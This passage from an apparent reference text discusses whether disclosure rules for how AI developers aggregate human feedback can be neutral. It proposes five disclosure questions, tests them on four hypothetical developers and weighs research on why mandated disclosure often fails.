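A disclosure rule is less neutral in the work it requires. A developer who pooled its feedback must collect new data to complete the form, while one who kept individual answers already has much of what it needs. The amount of work therefore depends more on the data than on the target. WeBuildAI has an aggregate target but keeps individual preferences, while calibrated sets of reward models are pluralistic but don't need annotators' identities. Still, pooled feedback usually goes with an aggregate target, so the rule would probably require more work from developers who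 choose one.

Despite this objection, a disclosure rule can be neutral if it applies the same requirements to everyone, just as the town's field was open to both sports. Small developers may still need relief. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that much of the cost of disclosure is the same for large and small businesses. They cite New York City's calorie-labeling law, which applied only to chains of 15 or more restaurants.

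### Four developers fill in the original form

A city allocation tool collects every resident's rankings of three budget plans and recommends one. Its developer can complete the form without any identification gap. The form is neutral for this developer, but it omits the aggregation rule, which residents are most likely to contest.

A chatbot with one default gives cautious advice because that does the least harm. If a regulator applied subgroup error to behavior, this chatbot would rank last in the table above. A single default can also present a range of views. When Fisher and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its political opinions, GPT-4o itself labeled 99.3% of its answers as presenting several reasonable views. The form has no place to explain either the concern about harm or the range of views.

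A steerable chatbot lets users choose its perspective, so its subgroup errors could be close to zero. The disclosure form would then make the chatbot look better than it is, because the form doesn't cover the perspectives the company refuses to offer, the users who never find the setting, or the people outside the conversation who may suffer from what a user asks for.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish uniform neutrality, where a system treats all users consistently, from reflective neutrality, where it mirrors each user's bias. They treat both as ways of approximating neutrality. Of the two, they credit only the first with fairness and safety, and only the second with user agency. A disclosure form that favored steerable chatbots would therefore favor one idea of neutrality over another.

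A model trained on written principles may have no human annotators to divide into subgroups, but somebody still decided who could contribute to the principles and how to resolve conflicts among them. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, the researchers who introduced this method chose their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way". It would be useful to know how developers chose their principles, but the original form doesn't require them to report this.

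### A wording that asks everyone for the same things

The following wording is this reference's own construction, not a published standard. It asks every developer to answer five questions:

1. Does the system make one decision that binds everyone, or can people get different results? If some parts are binding and others are not, which are which?
2. Whose views count, and why theirs? If the target depends on something other than people's views, what is it and who chose it?
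3. What rule settles conflicts among those views or principles?
4. Who loses by the target's own measure, and by how much?
5. What could you not estimate, what data would have allowed you to, and why did you not collect it?

The table shows how the four developers might answer. The details are hypothetical, and the steerable chatbot here uses people's past conversations to infer what they want.

| | City tool | One default | Steerable chatbot | Written principles |
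|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes | No, users can ask for blunt advice | Only the limits on what users can change | The principles are, but users can change the tone |
| Whose views? | All ten residents equally | A sample of users | Each user, within the company's limits | Three lawyers hired by the company |
| Rule | Highest total value | Least total harm | Follow the inferred preference | Honesty comes before kindness |
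| Who loses? | Six residents, who get 5 each when another plan would give them 10 | Users who want bluntness, at 1 unit of harm each | The one user in five whose wishes it misreads | Users with medical questions, who get the most misleading answers |
| Not estimated | Whether residents exaggerated | How many users would ask for bluntness | Harm to people outside the conversation | Whether the public would accept the principles |

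All four developers answer the same questions. None of them has to treat subgroup error as a failure, and the questions avoid labels that praise a target. The developer who relies on written principles can answer every question without pretending that preferences have authority.

The wording is less help in identifying subgroups that lose out. The losers are easy to identify in the city's case, because residents with different interests get different amounts from the same plan. A chatbot's developer still has to decide which users to compare, and may overlook the ones who do worst. An auditor who can request other comparisons would help with both targets.

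Letting developers use their own measure has another weakness. If the city tool followed a majority vote, its developer could truthfully report that four residents were outvoted without disclosing that the winning plan was worth 10 to each of the six in the majority and only 1 to each of the four. A common measure would make such results comparable, but the choice of measure would again favor some targets.

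A partial solution is to require more disclosure when a decision is binding. The developer would then publish how people ranked or valued the options, as far as privacy allows, so that outsiders could apply other measures. People can't opt out of a binding decision, and that justifies the extra requirement whichever target one prefers. The requirement would still apply mostly to aggregate targets, because developers use them most often for binding decisions.

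The burden also remains uneven, though a developer with pooled feedback can easily answer the last question by admitting what it doesn't know. If that admission were enough, the rule would reward ignorance, so developers also have to explain why they didn't collect the missing data. "It would have cost more than the whole project" is a better answer for a small research group than for a large company.

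This wording can be neutral in its aim, its justification and its treatment of the two targets, but not in its effect. It also assumes that people affected by a system should be able to find out how it treats them, which is not a neutral position. A developer that thinks it owes the public no explanation will reject the rule, whichever target it uses. Patten argues that neutrality can rest on values that are not themselves neutral, as when a country stays out of a dispute between two neighbors to keep the friendship of a third. Fisher and colleagues similarly allow that a neutral justification may be possible for people who accept an underlying value such as tolerance.

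### Whether disclosure changes conduct

A neutral rule may still achieve nothing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reviewed research on mandated disclosure in lending, medicine, contracts and other fields, and concluded that it chronically fails. They criticize laws that require specialists to give standard information to laypeople facing a decision, but don't claim that information never helps.

People seldom read or understand such disclosures, partly because there are so many. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a US mortgage form that did well in experiments but is only one of at least 50 forms borrowers receive at a real closing. A chatbot user who found five answers about aggregation in the terms of service would probably skip them too. Reading them might not help much either, since Fisher and colleagues cite research in which politically biased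 models influenced people's decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

Companies can also comply without revealing much. European law required the leaflets in medicine packages to list all side effects, but 40% of the leaflets in one study didn't indicate how likely any side effect was. When US health plans had to disclose how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might make care worse, and many presented them as rewards for good care. An AI company could likewise describe discarding minority judgments as "quality control". Standard wording would limit this. The warnings that US police give suspects have no standard wording, and surveys found 945 versions, from 21 to 408 words long.

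Disclosure sometimes makes conduct worse. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite evidence that publishing hospitals' quality scores helped healthier patients and harmed sicker ones. A hospital can improve its score by avoiding difficult cases, and a developer that must report who loses could similarly recruit fewer annotators whose views are hard to predict. That is a reason to require developers to report whose views count as well as who loses.

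They also warn that lawmakers may adopt disclosure in place of stronger protection. In US contract law, a company that has properly disclosed an oppressive term may find it easier to keep that term in force. A city could similarly answer a complaint about its budget by pointing to a completed disclosure form. Residents bound by the decision need a way to challenge it, and publishing the aggregation rule doesn't give them one.

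Other scholars think the critique goes too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. Bubb, in *TMI?*, a review of their book, argues that how best to design disclosure is still unsettled.

Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence also concerns readers unlike those who would use these disclosures most, who are likely to be auditors, regulators, researchers, city councils and businesses choosing a model. These readers have more time and expertise than a borrower at a closing, and some can refuse to approve or buy a system. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that expert intermediaries don't need mandates to do their work, which is plausible for a restaurant critic, who can taste the food. An auditor can test a chatbot's answers but can't tell from them whose judgments counted, and two aggregation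 rules may produce the same answers to every prompt in the test. Voluntary reporting hasn't filled the gap, since major developers now publish little about their annotators.

Disclosure could also affect developers before anybody reads it. Developers who pool feedback usually haven't chosen an aggregation rule, so having to name one might prompt them to compare the alternatives while they can still collect the data those alternatives require. This is a reason to require answers both before data collection and at release. Researchers could test the idea by randomly assigning some development teams to answer the five questions at the start of a project, then checking whether those teams kept more individual data or chose different rules than the other teams.
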